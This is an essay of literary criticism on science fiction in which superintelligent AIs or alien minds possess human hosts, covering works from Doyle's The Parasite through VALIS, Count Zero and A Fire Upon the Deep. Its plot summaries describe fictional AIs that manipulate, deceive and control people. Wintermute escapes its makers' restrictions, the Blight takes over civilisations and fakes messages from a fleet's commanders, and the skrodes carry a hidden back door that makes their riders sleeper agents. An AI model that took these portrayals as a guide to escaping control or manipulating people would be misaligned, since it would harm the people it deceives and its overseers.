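# Science fiction in which a superintelligent AI enters a human mind, and what it assumes about the AI's motives

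## What these stories are and where the idea of a mind in a human host came from

Some science fiction puts an artificial intelligence (AI) inside a human being. In "Entity", an episode of the television series *Stargate SG-1*, an alien computer intelligence takes over a military base's computers, then jumps into the body of Samantha Carter, one of the main characters, to tell people what it intends. The *Wetware Body* page of TV Tropes, a fan-maintained catalogue of plot devices, lists dozens of other cases from novels, films, comics and games. Several of the fullest treatments appeared between 1981 and 2018, from Philip K. Dick's novel *VALIS* to Leigh Whannell's film *Upgrade*. They differ on what such an AI would want and whether the host's mind would survive its arrival.

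The AI in these stories is a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It enters the body or mind of a human, called its host. This excludes uploading, a more popular theme in which a human personality passes into a machine. The *Computers* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the field's main reference work, describes uploading stories as ones in which computers absorb people. A robot in human shape doesn't count either, since nobody lived in its body before it did. Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels are a borderline case, because their AIs occupy human bodies that were grown without memories, so no person lived in them before.

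### Possession, parasitism, symbiosis, merger

Possession means that another mind controls a host's body, whether or not the host agreed. Carter's case is possession, and would be even if she had invited the intelligence in.

Parasitism is a lasting association in which one party benefits and the other is harmed. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, gives two real examples of parasites that also steer their hosts: a fungus that manipulates ants into spreading its spores, and *Toxoplasma*, a microbe that draws mice towards cats, which kill them. Most writers on science fiction use "symbiosis" to mean a lasting association that benefits both parties, though biologists use it for any close association, including parasitism. Human gut bacteria, for example, benefit both parties by digesting fibre for a person who feeds and houses them. A merger joins an AI and a human into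 one mind, after which neither exists separately.

"Possession" refers to who controls the body, while "parasitism" and "symbiosis" refer to who benefits, so a possessor could in principle leave its host better off.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach another goal. For someone saving up for a holiday, the holiday is the final goal and the savings are instrumental. Philosophers use this distinction to argue about what a real superintelligence would want. In fiction, a host's safety often depends on whether the mind inside it values the host for its own sake or only as a means. In Brian Aldiss's *Hothouse* (1962), an intelligent morel fungus attaches itself to a man named Gren, speaks inside his head and offers to help him. Its final goal is to spread itself as widely as it can. It sees Gren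 as a means to that goal and finds him slightly disappointing, so when a huge, mindless sea creature turns up, the fungus pushes him towards it to see whether it would make a better host.

### From demons to alien parasites

Long before computers, people told stories of demons that enter a person and speak through them, and science fiction used the same plot well before the invader was a machine. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Parasitism and Symbiosis* describes tales in which an internal parasite usurps its victim's will as metaphors for both demonic possession and vampirism. Its early examples include a short novel by Arthur Conan Doyle, which it dates to 1895, though the title page has 1894.

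Doyle's *The Parasite* is the diary of Austin Gilroy, a professor who sits for a series of experiments with a mesmerist, Miss Penclosa. She falls in love with him, though he is engaged to someone else. He comes to realise that she can project herself into his body and command it, and he compares her to a hermit crab creeping into a whelk's shell. When her influence is slight, her subject knows what he is doing but cannot stop himself; when it is strong, he is unconscious. One night Gilroy locks himself in and pushes the key under the door. A force drags him off the couch, and he finds himself trying to retrieve the key with a quill pen and then, because the quill is too short, with a paper-knife. He notes that his judgment was cool and keen throughout, so Miss Penclosa can use his reasoning as well as his body. He describes a "double consciousness" in which a feebler self resists a dominant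 alien will.

Then he tells her that he loathes her, and her motive becomes revenge. Visit Portsmouth's *The Parasitic Miss Penclosa* (2024) recounts how she humiliates him in his work until he loses his post, forces him to commit a crime, and sends him in a trance to his fiancée's home, where he comes to his senses holding a still-full bottle of sulphuric acid. He decides to murder Miss Penclosa, but she dies before he can.

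Gilroy insists that Miss Penclosa's power is not supernatural. It ebbs when she is ill, so he reasons that it must obey physical laws nobody has yet worked out. The story thus describes something like demonic possession without the religious explanation, which leaves later writers free to supply their own mechanism. Gilroy had agreed to the sittings, but not to the hold they gave her over him, which he could not end.

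Robert Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters* (1951) replaced the mesmerist with an invading species. Slugs from Saturn's moon Titan take over human bodies and know whatever their hosts know. EBSCO's *The Puppet Masters by Robert A. Heinlein* adds that the slugs work through the nervous system and can make hosts suppress information about them, and that the narrator, a secret agent, falls under their control. Critics have often read Cold War invasion stories like this one as metaphors for communism. Unlike Miss Penclosa, the slugs feel neither love nor spite toward any particular person. They use hosts for their bodies and for what they know about other people.

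### The turn towards symbionts

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports a dramatic change of emphasis after the Second World War. Associations that look parasitic often turn out to be symbiotic, and when a human and an alien mind share a body, the story usually treats the arrangement as at least potentially good for both. Its examples include Hal Clement's *Needle* (serialized in the magazine *Astounding* in 1949 and published as a book in 1950), Algis Budrys's "Silent Brother" (1956) and F. Paul Wilson's *Healer* (1976). Even Christopher Evans's *The Insider* (1981), a bleak novel about a mind parasite, has some sympathy for the parasite.

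Ted White, who edited the magazines *Amazing Stories* and *Fantastic* through the 1970s, wrote *By Furies Possessed* (1970) as a conscious reply to Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters*. In the summary by its publisher, ReAnimus, Tad Dameron has to escort Bjonn, a visitor from a world called Farhome, on the last leg of a journey to Earth, and finds something ominous in his eyes and manner. Bjonn slips away, Dameron's partner goes too, and Bjonn reappears as the leader of a new and spreading religion. Dameron concludes, as a Heinlein hero would, that humanity is under attack. According to the Encyclopedia, White was criticizing the xenophobia implicit in Heinlein's novel, its readiness to treat a strange mind in a human body as an enemy.

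Stories about friendly symbionts and hostile parasites overlapped. *Needle*, which has a friendly symbiont, came out before *The Puppet Masters*, and the Encyclopedia's list of hostile parasites continues through Colin Wilson's *The Mind Parasites* (1967) to Damon Knight's *CV* (1985). After the war, the hostile parasite seems to have stopped being the only option. By the 1980s the friendly symbiont was familiar enough for writers to subvert readers' expectations of it. In the first part of Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989), alien "cruciforms" repeatedly bring their hosts back from death, but the hosts lose some of their intelligence each time.

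The *Stargate* series offers something close to a controlled comparison between forced and consensual hosting. The Goa'uld are parasites that take human hosts by force. A Goa'uld can read its host's memories, pass for the host among friends and family, and torture or kill the host at will, and many of them pose as gods. The Tok'ra belong to the same species, but they join only with hosts who consent, and they live with them as symbionts. Since the biology is the same, only consent makes the host a partner rather than a slave. If a Tok'ra has the same powers as a Goa'uld, its host is safe only as long as the Tok'ra respects the bargain.

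### Computers take the part

In the magazine science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s, artificial brains were more likely to attack people than to possess them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that they had a distinct tendency to go mad and turn on their creators. Later science fiction linked possession to machines. In *Plague of Pythons*, Pohl (1962) described a world in which anyone may lose control of their body without warning. The novel kept the old demonic vocabulary, but the cause is an electronic transmitter, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Identity Transfer*.

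In Philip José Farmer's *A Private Cosmos* (1968), the villains are the Black Bellers, AIs that take over human bodies. They evolved inside devices whose makers meant them only to store and transfer human personalities, so the means of entering a body existed before the AIs did.

In Martin Caidin's *The God Machine*, from the same year, a computer acts on human minds without living in one. Steve Rand works on Project 79, a secret US government attempt to create AI. He survives an attempt on his life, realises that the machine is trying to control people's minds and take over the world, and sets out to destroy it. Vineyard's *Two by Martin Caidin* (2016) describes a final conflict in which Rand has to enter the computer's lethal radioactive core.

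Readers have disagreed about the machine's motive. Vineyard thinks it may have achieved true AI, and Kirkus Reviews' *The God Machine* (1968) saw a Frankenstein ready to take over its own programmers. Spencer (1998), in *$6 Million Man*, a post to a newsgroup on space history, instead admired the book for portraying a computer that never develops a will of its own but follows plausible orders whose implications the people who gave them had not foreseen. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *AI*, most writers would require an AI to be self-aware. If Spencer is right, Project 79 fails that test but is no less dangerous.

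In Dean Koontz's *Demon Seed* (1973), which Donald Cammell filmed in 1977, a computer called Proteus wants a body. It takes over an automated house, imprisons Susan, who lives there, and impregnates her. Its reasons vary between versions. In the novel, according to The Bedlam Files' *Demon Seed Novel, Movie and Rewrite*, Proteus first wants to create a race of computerised humans. After a miscarriage it tries again, this time for a body in which it can have sex with Susan, but a last-minute rescue stops it.

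Accounts of the film also differ on why the computer, Proteus, wants a child. Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed (Film)* treats the child as Proteus's route to freedom. Reverse Shot's *Enter the Blue Void* treats it as a way to touch and feel the physical world, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Demon Seed* treats it as the start of a super-race that combines human and machine. All three could be true, and it is hard to say which is the final goal and which are means to it. Susan gives in after Proteus threatens her and puts electrodes in her brain. Proteus destroys itself as its sponsors prepare to shut it down. The child that emerges from the incubator is a copy of Susan's dead daughter, and it says in Proteus's voice that it is alive.

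### Five questions

These older stories differ on the same points as the later ones about AI. The first is how the mind enters its host. Doyle used mesmerism and Koontz used a pregnancy. If a writer chooses an implant or a network instead, that choice also determines who is at risk and whether anyone could have kept the AI out.

Whether the host agreed is a separate question from whether the host can withdraw. Gilroy volunteers but then cannot leave. Susan says yes after being imprisoned, which few people would call agreement.

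Control of the body is rarely all or nothing. Gilroy watches his own hand work the paper-knife, and in *Hothouse* the morel sometimes persuades Gren and sometimes forces him to move.

Another question is what the AI wants, and whether it values the host as an end or only as a means. If the host is only a means, the AI might abandon them for a better one.

The last question is what remains of the person, and even someone who gets away may not be simply better off. When Aldiss's fungus tries to pass to Gren's child, Gren's companions intercept it, and he has his head to himself again. He is free, as Matthews observes, but also lonely and limited. He remembers holding knowledge in ways his former self never could, and he can see calmly why he welcomed the fungus at first.

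## VALIS and Count Zero: machine intelligences as gods and spirits

In Philip K. Dick's *VALIS* (1981) and William Gibson's *Count Zero* (1986), vast intelligences enter human minds, and the people who meet them explain the experience through religion. Dick's hero believes a god has revealed itself to him, while Gibson's characters believe they are dealing with spirits who help people in return for something. The god and the spirits would want different things from people, so each writer's choice of religion is also a guess about the intelligence's motives.

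### Dick's experiences of 1974

*VALIS* grew out of visions that Dick began having in February 1974. He was at home in California, recovering from dental surgery, when a woman from the pharmacy delivered his medication. She wore a gold fish pendant and told him it was a symbol of early Christianity. According to Oxford University Press' *Philip K. Dick's spiritual epiphany* (2016), he then saw a flash of pink light and collapsed onto his bed, where he had visions of abstract paintings, followed by philosophical ideas and engineering blueprints. Over the next few months he saw scenes of ancient Rome superimposed on his suburban neighbourhood. He also glimpsed a humanoid being that blended in with its surroundings, and named it Zebra.

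Techgnosis' *Philip K. Dick's Divine Interference* (1996) recounts that Dick also heard a compassionate female voice from outer space, which he called the "AI voice". Once, while he was listening to the Beatles' "Strawberry Fields Forever", the pink light told him that his infant son was about to die. Dick rushed the boy to a doctor, who found a potentially fatal hernia.

McKee (2011) writes in *Philip K. Dick* that Dick felt as if another personality were taking him over, but that it was not hostile and wanted to fix what was broken in his life and in the universe. Dick described the experience to the interviewer Charles Platt as "an invasion of my mind by a transcendentally rational mind," and said it was almost as if he had been insane all his life and had suddenly become sane (quoted in Open Culture's *Philip K. Dick Takes You Inside His Life-Changing Mystical Experience*, 2014).

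Dick spent much of his last eight years trying to work out what had happened, in some 8,000 pages of notes that he called the *Exegesis*. Oxford University Press lists some of the explanations he considered: Soviet telepaths, an extraterrestrial satellite, a first-century Christian named Thomas, a version of himself from an alternate dimension, the spirit of his dead twin sister, and mental illness. McKee adds the Holy Spirit and Dick's late friend Bishop James Pike. He would announce that he had found the ultimate explanation, then second-guess it within a page or two.

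Tessa Dick, his wife at the time, suspected that his visions were caused by radiation from electronic equipment stashed in the abandoned flat next door, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). Dick's biographer Lawrence Sutin thought the most likely physical cause was temporal lobe epilepsy, which can produce visions. Dick was also paranoid, probably because he took amphetamines to write faster. According to the summary on The World Dick Made, a fan site, he conceded at one point in the *Exegesis* that the pink beam was sunlight reflecting off a fish sticker in his window.

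The hernia was real, and it is the only part of the story that somebody else could check. But it was one correct warning among months of unverifiable visions, and the account of how Dick knew about it is his own. He also said, in a passage that Strange Horizons quotes, that the female voice had spoken to him now and then since high school, well before that February, so painkillers and a pendant can't be the whole explanation.

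### Living information

In the novel, Dick splits himself into two characters. Phil Dick, the narrator, is a fairly level-headed science fiction writer. Horselover Fat is the visionary who has had the experiences. Fat's name translates Dick's own, since "Philip" is Greek for "lover of horses" and *dick* is German for "fat". Phil admits early on that he is Fat, and says he is writing in the third person to gain some objectivity.

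*Tractates Cryptica Scriptura*, the numbered notes at the end of the book, sets out Fat's theory of what entered him (Dick, 1981). It describes a "plasmate", a form of energy that is also living information. Unlike a text, which needs a scribe, the plasmate can copy itself. It lay dormant for almost two thousand years in a buried library of early Christian-era manuscripts in Egypt, then began seeking hosts after people dug up the manuscripts in 1945 and read them. It enters a person by travelling up the optic nerve to the pineal body, a small gland deep in the brain, and uses the brain to replicate itself. Dick calls a human who has bonded with it a "homoplasmate" and the arrangement an "interspecies symbiosis".

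The plasmate is unusually hard to keep out because it enters through the eyes, as light or text, and nobody can decide whether to let in information before knowing what it is. Fat never agrees to the bond, and the notes contain no procedure for ending it. It annexes the human to the plasmate permanently.

The plasmate in *VALIS* is an immortal mind that moves on when its human host dies, which is why nobody has ever managed to kill it. Dick's version of the crucifixion is bleak for a story about a benevolent symbiont. When Jesus cries out on the cross, he is calling to Elijah, one of the plasmate's names, but it has already left him and he dies alone.

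### How far VALIS is a machine

*VALIS* stands for Vast Active Living Intelligence System, which could describe a computer or a god. Dick came closer to choosing the computer in *Radio Free Albemuth*, his first attempt to turn his experiences of 1974 into fiction. He wrote it in 1976, and it was published in 1985, after his death. Its hero, Nicholas Brady, receives information through a pink beam from a hidden satellite in Earth's orbit. The satellite relays an extraterrestrial intelligence that at times pushes Brady's ego aside and takes full control of his body and brain. While possessed, he can do complex calculations and knows things he never learned.

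When Dick rewrote the story as *VALIS*, he moved the satellite into a film. Fat and his friends see a science fiction movie, also called *Valis*, and recognise Fat's private revelations on the screen. They then have to decide whether to believe in the satellite. EBSCO's *VALIS by Philip K. Dick* describes VALIS as an alien intelligence, a sophisticated mechanism, or pure living information. Later the friends meet Sophia, a two-year-old messiah, and can't settle what she is either. *Postmodernism and the Birth of the Author in Philip K. Dick's Valis* (Palmer, 1991) points out that they see her both as a deity and as a computer terminal for an AI system.

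In the notes at the end, Dick goes further and makes everyone part of the machine. People are "memory coils" in a "computer-like thinking system" that has recorded thousands of years of experience and can't retrieve it. VALIS doesn't have to enter a human mind from outside, because human minds are already part of the system. Dick was using the vocabulary of computing to describe God, not to predict what a computer might become. VALIS still belongs with the fictional AIs because it raises the same question of why such a mind would bother with a person.

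### What VALIS wants

VALIS informs people, as when it warns Fat about his son. It also heals them. According to the notes, the Mind that makes up the universe has gone mad with grief and has built a physician to cure itself. The physician moves through the Mind as a white blood cell moves through the bloodstream. VALIS also frees people from what Dick calls the Black Iron Prison, the tyranny of a Roman Empire that never ended and whose recent Caesar was Richard Nixon.

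In Dick's account, the plasmate restores a person to sanity by entering them, whereas in Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters* people are sane until something gets into them. In his notes, Dick traces the word "idiot" to a word for "private" and argues that everyone has become an idiot in this sense, isolated in a mind that ought to share the thoughts of the whole. He compares the plasmate's cure to Jesus casting out devils.

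VALIS heals people because they are faulty parts of itself, so its motive is not entirely selfless. Dick writes that recovering lost memories matters to the individual but has "greater and further importance for the system as a whole", which needs the data. This motive is reassuring as long as a person's interests coincide with the system's. If they diverge, the system might discard the person, much as a body sheds cells it generally looks after.

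In *Radio Free Albemuth*, VALIS discards people it has guided. It steers Brady into a job at a record company so that he can hide messages in pop songs that will wake people up to the regime that rules them. The regime finds out and executes Brady and Sadassa Silvia, who has also been taking instructions from VALIS. It sends their friend Phil, the narrator, to a prison camp, where he hears a different record with the same message playing on a transistor radio. VALIS had been using him and his friends as a decoy so that a more popular band could get its record out. The plan is meant to help humanity, and it works, but the people who trusted VALIS most did not know they were expendable.

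Palmer raises another worry, that even a kind god might erase the people it helps. Gods in Dick's fiction threaten to absorb people into a unity in which the differences between them disappear, and Palmer argues that it ultimately doesn't matter whether that unity is malign or benign. A passage in *VALIS* about the god Dionysos contains the same warning: "You worship a god and he pays you back by taking you over." Dick calls the bond between human and plasmate a symbiosis, but if the two actually merge, it's unclear whether the person would still exist to benefit from the cure.

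### Whether Fat is ill

Dick gives his readers many reasons to distrust Fat. One of Fat's friends kills herself, then he tries to kill himself, and later another friend is dying of cancer. He is half of a split personality. One of his therapists orders him to read Genesis, which he has already read too often, and another shares many of his ideas.

Fat's best evidence that he has encountered a god is his son's hernia. His friend Kevin objects that if the power to heal is the sure sign of a god, then the local hospital is the best church in town. Palmer thinks the novel acknowledges this objection and then ignores it. Fat has also spoken an ancient form of Greek he never learned, though this is much less useful to anyone. The rest of the evidence is mostly texts that match other texts. The film matches Fat's notes, and its makers, when he finds them, agree with him that three-eyed visitors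 educated the human race. They might all be right, or they might share a delusion. The film depresses Fat, though it seems to prove him right.

The rock star Eric Lampton, his wife Linda and the composer Brent Mini made the film, and Sophia is living with them. She tells the visitors that they are right about VALIS and that people should worship humanity rather than gods. In her presence Phil and Fat become one person again. Two days later Mini, already incurably ill from contact with the god, accidentally kills her with a laser. Fat splits off from Phil again and travels the world looking for the next saviour. Phil stays at home and watches television for messages.

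So the healing doesn't last on either reading. If Fat is ill, there was no VALIS, and meeting Sophia gave him a brief remission. If he is well, VALIS is real, but it has cured one man for two days and poisoned another. Palmer suggests that readers are disconcerted more by their growing suspicion that Philip K. Dick himself believes in VALIS. They can dismiss an implausible character, but it is harder to know how to respond to an author who seems to be reporting fact.

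### From Wintermute to the loa

The history of Gibson's intelligences starts in his first novel, *Neuromancer* (1984), whose plot Yadav (2023) summarises in *Cyberpunk's not dead*. Case is a hacker who used to work in cyberspace, a shared virtual world that people enter by connecting their brains to a console called a deck. He stole from his employers, and they poisoned his nervous system so that he could never go back. Armitage, a former soldier, promises to remove the toxins if Case will carry out some thefts. Armitage is controlled by Wintermute, an AI built by a rich family called Tessier-Ashpool. Wintermute wants to join up with its other half, an AI named Neuromancer, and escape the restrictions that the family placed on both. It succeeds, the combined mind spreads through the whole of cyberspace, and Case asks it whether it is God.

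Wintermute controls Armitage, who still grieves over a military operation called Screaming Fist, without bargaining with him. It doesn't bargain with the Rastafarians of an orbital colony who help Case, either. The novelist Samuel R. Delany observed that Wintermute imitates their music so well that they can't tell the difference, and uses it to make them do exactly what it wants. *Antimancer* (Csicsery-Ronay, 1995) describes the two AIs of *Neuromancer* as basically indifferent to the humans who work for them.

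*Count Zero* takes place seven years later, and the great mind has broken apart. Gibson hardly explains why. Yadav reports a suggestion in the novels that it vanished after meeting another planetary intelligence, while Csicsery-Ronay finds no explanation and thinks none is needed. Hackers in cyberspace now meet powerful presences with the names and manners of the loa, the spirits of Haitian Vodou. Gibson implies that these presences are the mind's fragments.

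Gibson said that he came to Vodou by chance, through a *National Geographic* article, but it fit the novel well. *Religion, Spirituality, and Technology in the Sprawl Trilogy* (Mazer, 2005) quotes a passage in which a man named Beauvoir explains the religion to Bobby Newmark, a young hacker whose idea of faith comes from a Scientologist aunt and a Catholic neighbour. Beauvoir says Vodou is about "getting things done", not salvation. There is a God, Gran Met, but he is too big and too far away to care whether anyone is poor. So people go to lesser spirits, who have all the virtues and vices of a large family, much as someone with a grievance goes to a person on the street who can settle it. Mazer notes that the combined AI of *Neuromancer* would be Gran Met in this scheme. That AI was too remote for anyone to deal with, but its fragments are small enough to have wants, as the lesser spirits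 do.

Beauvoir's associate Lucas can describe the same thing in engineering terms. A woman named Jackie is the "horse" of a loa called Danbala, meaning that he enters and rides her. Lucas tells Bobby to think of Jackie as a deck and Danbala as an icebreaker, a program for cutting through security software. Danbala slots into Jackie, who then cuts through. Bobby asks what cyberspace is, then, and Lucas answers that it is the world. Neither vocabulary is meant to replace the other, and a character called the Finn uses neither. He says there are things out there and sees no reason why there shouldn't be, since the oceans had mermaids.

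### What is in Angie Mitchell's head

Jackie's religion has a ritual tradition of calling spirits down, but Angie Mitchell's case is different because somebody has altered her brain. Turner, a mercenary who specialises in stealing scientists from corporations, goes to the Arizona desert to collect her father from a biotechnology company and comes away with Angie instead. Her head contains "biosoft", biological software that is supposed to bridge the gap between cyberspace and the human world. Csicsery-Ronay describes the loa, who call her the Virgin, as constructing a mediator in her.

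Possession in *Count Zero* lets a mind with no body act in the physical world, because a loa that rides someone controls that person. This gives the loa a clearer use for a human host than VALIS ever has. Csicsery-Ronay writes that Angie's father, Mitchell, was striving for "Faustian knowledge", after the scholar who promised the devil his own soul in exchange for learning. If the comparison holds, Mitchell got the knowledge, but the agreement bound his daughter, who had no part in making it.

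The loa nevertheless oppose the novel's villain, Josef Virek, a hugely wealthy man whose failing body survives in vats outside Stockholm and who hopes to escape from it into cyberspace. A loa in the form of Samedi, a spirit of the dead, kills him just in time. Turner returns to his childhood home and finds a family there. Angie becomes a star of simstim, entertainment that lets audiences share a performer's sensations. The public now uses her body for pleasure, as the loa used it to reach the world. She is still caught up in that life at the start of *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), the last book of the trilogy, and escapes it only by finding a substitute, Mona.

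### Dealing with a mind one doesn't understand

Treating AIs as loa assumes that they have wants of their own, which wasn't obviously true of Wintermute. The critic John Christie, whose essay Csicsery-Ronay discusses, points out that Wintermute has to act as it does because Marie-France Tessier-Ashpool programmed it to. Once her program no longer explains the AIs' behavior, something else has to, and Christie thinks religious language doesn't explain it adequately. He asks what humans can offer the loa in the deals they make, and why the loa would want to ride Angie at all. He also finds it hard to explain why another fragment, which floats in orbit, assembles scraps into beautiful boxes, though it may simply have nothing better to do.

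This is a fair complaint about the novel. Csicsery-Ronay agrees that the loa's purposes are obscure, and adds only that they depend on people more than Wintermute did, are more willing to help, and seem to need the deals they make. But the obscurity may be one of the more plausible things in the book's picture of life alongside much more capable minds. Beauvoir doesn't claim to know what the loa ultimately want, but he knows which of them to approach and what they can do. People deal with banks and governments in much the same way.

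Such a bargain is hard to enforce, as it was with the Tok'ra in *Stargate*. The stronger party needs a reason to keep its word, such as needing the weaker one again. As long as the loa need human hosts, people like Jackie have something to bargain with. An AI that had found another way to act in the world would no longer have that reason, and someone who didn't know why it had wanted a host couldn't tell when this had happened. Dick's characters are worse off, because revelation leaves them nothing to negotiate and they learn what VALIS intended for them only after it has happened.

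### Objections to Gibson's Vodou

Vodou is a living religion, and Gibson is a white North American who learned about it from a magazine. The historian Kathleen Biddick asked how readers should interpret his use of it. West African gods had already crossed the Atlantic with enslaved people, so their arrival in cyberspace could be another crossing and a gesture of solidarity. It could also be another case of colonisers taking the powers of the colonised for themselves.

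Csicsery-Ronay is sure that Gibson meant the first, but thinks he ended up sentimentalising his material. Delany had objected to the Rastafarians of *Neuromancer*, a handful of men with weak hearts and brittle bones who can't cope with cyberspace. *Count Zero* seems to correct this point by point, since its Black characters are healthy, central to the story and at home in the technology. Yet in Csicsery-Ronay's view, Gibson took a version of Vodou that had already lost its history and turned it into an allegory about computers. A reader writing about *Count Zero* at The Dream Variation (2016) similarly thought that Vodou makes good sense of the fragmented AIs, but that Jackie and Beauvoir sometimes speak in stereotypes and Gibson uses the religion as an instrument.

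Csicsery-Ronay also notes that the characters the loa possess are passive women. Jackie is a "horse" for the loa, Angie has them in her brain, and most of the other women in the book are passive too. He writes that Angie has a mythic position but not a personality. Gibson shows so little of her before the loa came that it is hard to say what possession does to her.

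## A Fire Upon the Deep: humans as instruments of rival superintelligences

Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) gives its superintelligences a practical reason to use humans, whereas it is hard to say why the loa of *Count Zero* want human hosts. Vinge's superintelligences, called Powers, are so far above humans that they pass for gods, but they can't live in most of the galaxy. A human can go there on their behalf.

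### Where a Power cannot go

Vinge invented a law of physics that keeps the Powers out of the inner galaxy. In the novel, the further a mind is from the centre of the galaxy, the more intelligent it can be. Earth is in the Slow Zone, where human brains work but conscious machines don't, and where nothing travels faster than light. Further out is the Beyond, a region of AIs, fast starships and countless species that share a communications network. The Powers live outside that, in the Transcend. Moving inwards impairs machines far more than living brains, so near the "Bottom" of the Beyond, next to the Slow Zone, a starship's computers fail while its crew can still think.

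After a Power manipulates her, Ravna Bergsndot, a librarian at a communications hub called Relay, compares people like herself to little fish. The fishers above can't live in the deep, but they have "lures and deadly tricks" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, *A Fire Upon the Deep*).

Vinge told McCauley in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009) that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible." He believed that technology would soon produce minds greater than human, an event he called the Singularity, and that nobody could describe what came after it. In another interview, Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he explained that the Zones make the Singularity a matter of space rather than time. A story can then include both superintelligences and characters readers can follow. But the best reason for a Power to want a human host is also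 Vinge's invention, because in a galaxy without Zones it could presumably send a machine.

### The Blight

Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the Beyond, sends researchers just inside the Transcend to open an archive that is billions of years old. A trader named Blueshell explains why such expeditions go wrong. Many recipes exist for exploiting the Transcend safely, but people can test them only by running them there, and a recipe becomes sentient when it runs on the machine it describes.

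The researchers wake a hostile Power, the Blight, which gradually takes over their laboratory. One ship escapes with children in cold sleep and a "Countermeasure" that can destroy the Blight. It lands on a planet at the Bottom, where the doglike natives, the Tines, kill the adults. Two of the children, Jefri and Johanna Olsndot, end up with rival factions of Tines.

Meanwhile the Blight spreads through the Beyond. The entry *Vinge, Vernor* in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction first describes it as destroying millions of civilisations, then corrects this to "absorbing" them. The critic John Clute, in his *Introduction* (2020) to a later edition, writes of populations "husked into obscene puppets". The Blight uses these people as bodies it controls remotely, regardless of their own wishes.

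The takeover can be hard to spot from a distance. Late in the novel, Ravna's ship contacts the commanders of a fleet from her home system, Sjandra Kei, over a link too poor for live pictures, and they refuse to help. One of her companions realises only when the link fails that the faces on the screen were outdated animations, and Ravna concludes that the Blight already controls the flagship.

The Blight's immediate aim is to find a defence program that escaped to the Bottom, more or less as an analyst on the network suggests. It needs crews for this because its own mind can't operate there. It is less clear what it wants with everyone else. Clute gives it a single goal, to transform the entire galaxy, but the same behaviour could serve many other goals if, as some AI theorists argue, most goals lead an agent to seek resources and power.

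### The Skroderiders' gift

Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk, who own Ravna's ship, are Skroderiders, plantlike creatures that can't move or keep short-term memories on their own. Each Rider sits on a wheeled machine called a skrode, which does both for it. The Riders believe that a benefactor gave their ancestors the skrodes billions of years ago.

During a stop for repairs, some local Riders touch Greenstalk's skrode. She slips away with them and helps set an ambush for her friends. Blueshell says afterwards that she did not seem to be under compulsion. According to SuperSummary, Greenstalk later describes wanting to kill her companions and feeling that another intelligence owned her completely. Because the Blight changes what she wants, she is much less able to resist than Doyle's Gilroy, who could still disapprove of what he was doing.

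Her companions work out that an earlier form of the Blight built the skrodes, and that each contains a means of control. The Riders are unusual sleeper agents because they have been in place for billions of years and don't know that they are agents. SuperSummary compares the skrodes to computer networks with a hidden back door, a growing worry when Vinge was writing. No Rider could have refused a skrode without giving up most of its mind. The skrodes have always helped the Riders, but have also left them open to possession at any moment.

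In this novel, suspicion of possible hosts can be as deadly as possession. Ravna's companion Pham Nuwen wants to warn the whole network, but she refuses because she expects the news to set off a massacre of billions of innocent Riders. She has just lost her family in such a massacre, when fanatics convinced that the Blight spreads through humans destroyed Sjandra Kei. They claim to have killed 25 billion people.

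### Old One and Pham Nuwen

Pham is the instrument of Old One, a Power that lives in the Transcend. Old One contacts Relay to learn about the Blight and the humans who released it, and it wants an agent there. According to SuperSummary, the company that runs Relay rebuilds Pham from 30,000-year-old fragments of several human bodies, and Old One supplies his memories. Pham remembers growing up as a prince on a medieval world called Canberra, then spending decades as an interstellar trader in the Slow Zone. Old One can speak through him when it likes.

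Whether this makes Pham a host depends on whether his memories are real. If Old One invented them, it has built a puppet with a false past, and Pham is a borderline case like the AIs in Simmons's *Hyperion* novels. If they are real, Old One has revived a dead man and taken over his body without asking him.

The Blight attacks Relay and kills Old One. As it dies, the Power warns Ravna through Pham's mouth that something very old and very big is eating it alive. It also packs as much of itself as it can into Pham's mind, which nearly kills him. Vinge calls this "godshatter". Critics describe the result differently. Minne (2019), in *A Fire upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge*, writes that Old One turns into Pham. Clute calls Pham a "partial" of the Power, lodged in a patched-up human psyche, and SuperSummary calls him a "living tool".

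Godshatter acts on Pham through trances, one of them lasting several days, whereas the morel in *Hothouse* talks to Gren. Pham comes out of a trance with a plan or a piece of knowledge he never learned, which is how he deduces the secret of the skrodes. In a space battle, he correctly tells an allied fleet which enemy ships to hit. Between trances, he is withdrawn and volatile, with what the novel calls "dark statues with sharp edges" crowding his head.

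At first Old One seems to want information. Once the Blight has mortally wounded it, Old One wants the Blight destroyed, but it couldn't do that from the Transcend even if it survived. The Countermeasure is at the Bottom, so someone has to retrieve it, and Pham, as a human, can make the journey with part of a Power's knowledge in his head.

### How much of Pham is left

Pham can't tell which of his thoughts are his own. He has briefly seen people as Old One saw them, and he tells Ravna that they are happy automatons running on trivial programs. She answers that this is a common idea in the Beyond, and that it must be just as true of the Powers. Pham disagrees, because Old One could make devices like the two of them. He may be wrong about the philosophy, but he has a point about his own position, since his maker could see how he worked and he can't.

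Pham isn't always under the Power's control. After Greenstalk's conversion, he wants to kill both Riders as a security risk, but he backs down when Ravna bluffs that she has rigged the ship to kill him if he tries. He doesn't see through the bluff until later. Blueshell warns that Pham's security precautions are making the ship's failing computers more dangerous. A fire then reaches the reactive armour Pham has built, and the explosion destroys the workshop and half their water. A Power in full control would probably have managed better, so the suspicion behind those precautions looks like Pham's own.

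It is harder to tell whether Pham's better impulses are his own. When Greenstalk disappears, he leaves the safety of the ship to look for her. In working notes later published in an annotated edition, Vinge asked why the godshatter didn't make Pham turn back, and tentatively answered that it knew how much the mission needed the Riders as pilots. If so, Pham's courage might be his own, but he could act on it only because it suited Old One.

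Blueshell raises the same problem near the end, when he sets off on a dangerous rescue and tells Pham that going proves he is not "the thrall of some Power". He dies saving Jefri, which is good evidence for his claim, since the Blight had no reason to want the boy safe with his rescuers. Pham has no equivalent test, because everything brave he does also serves Old One's plan.

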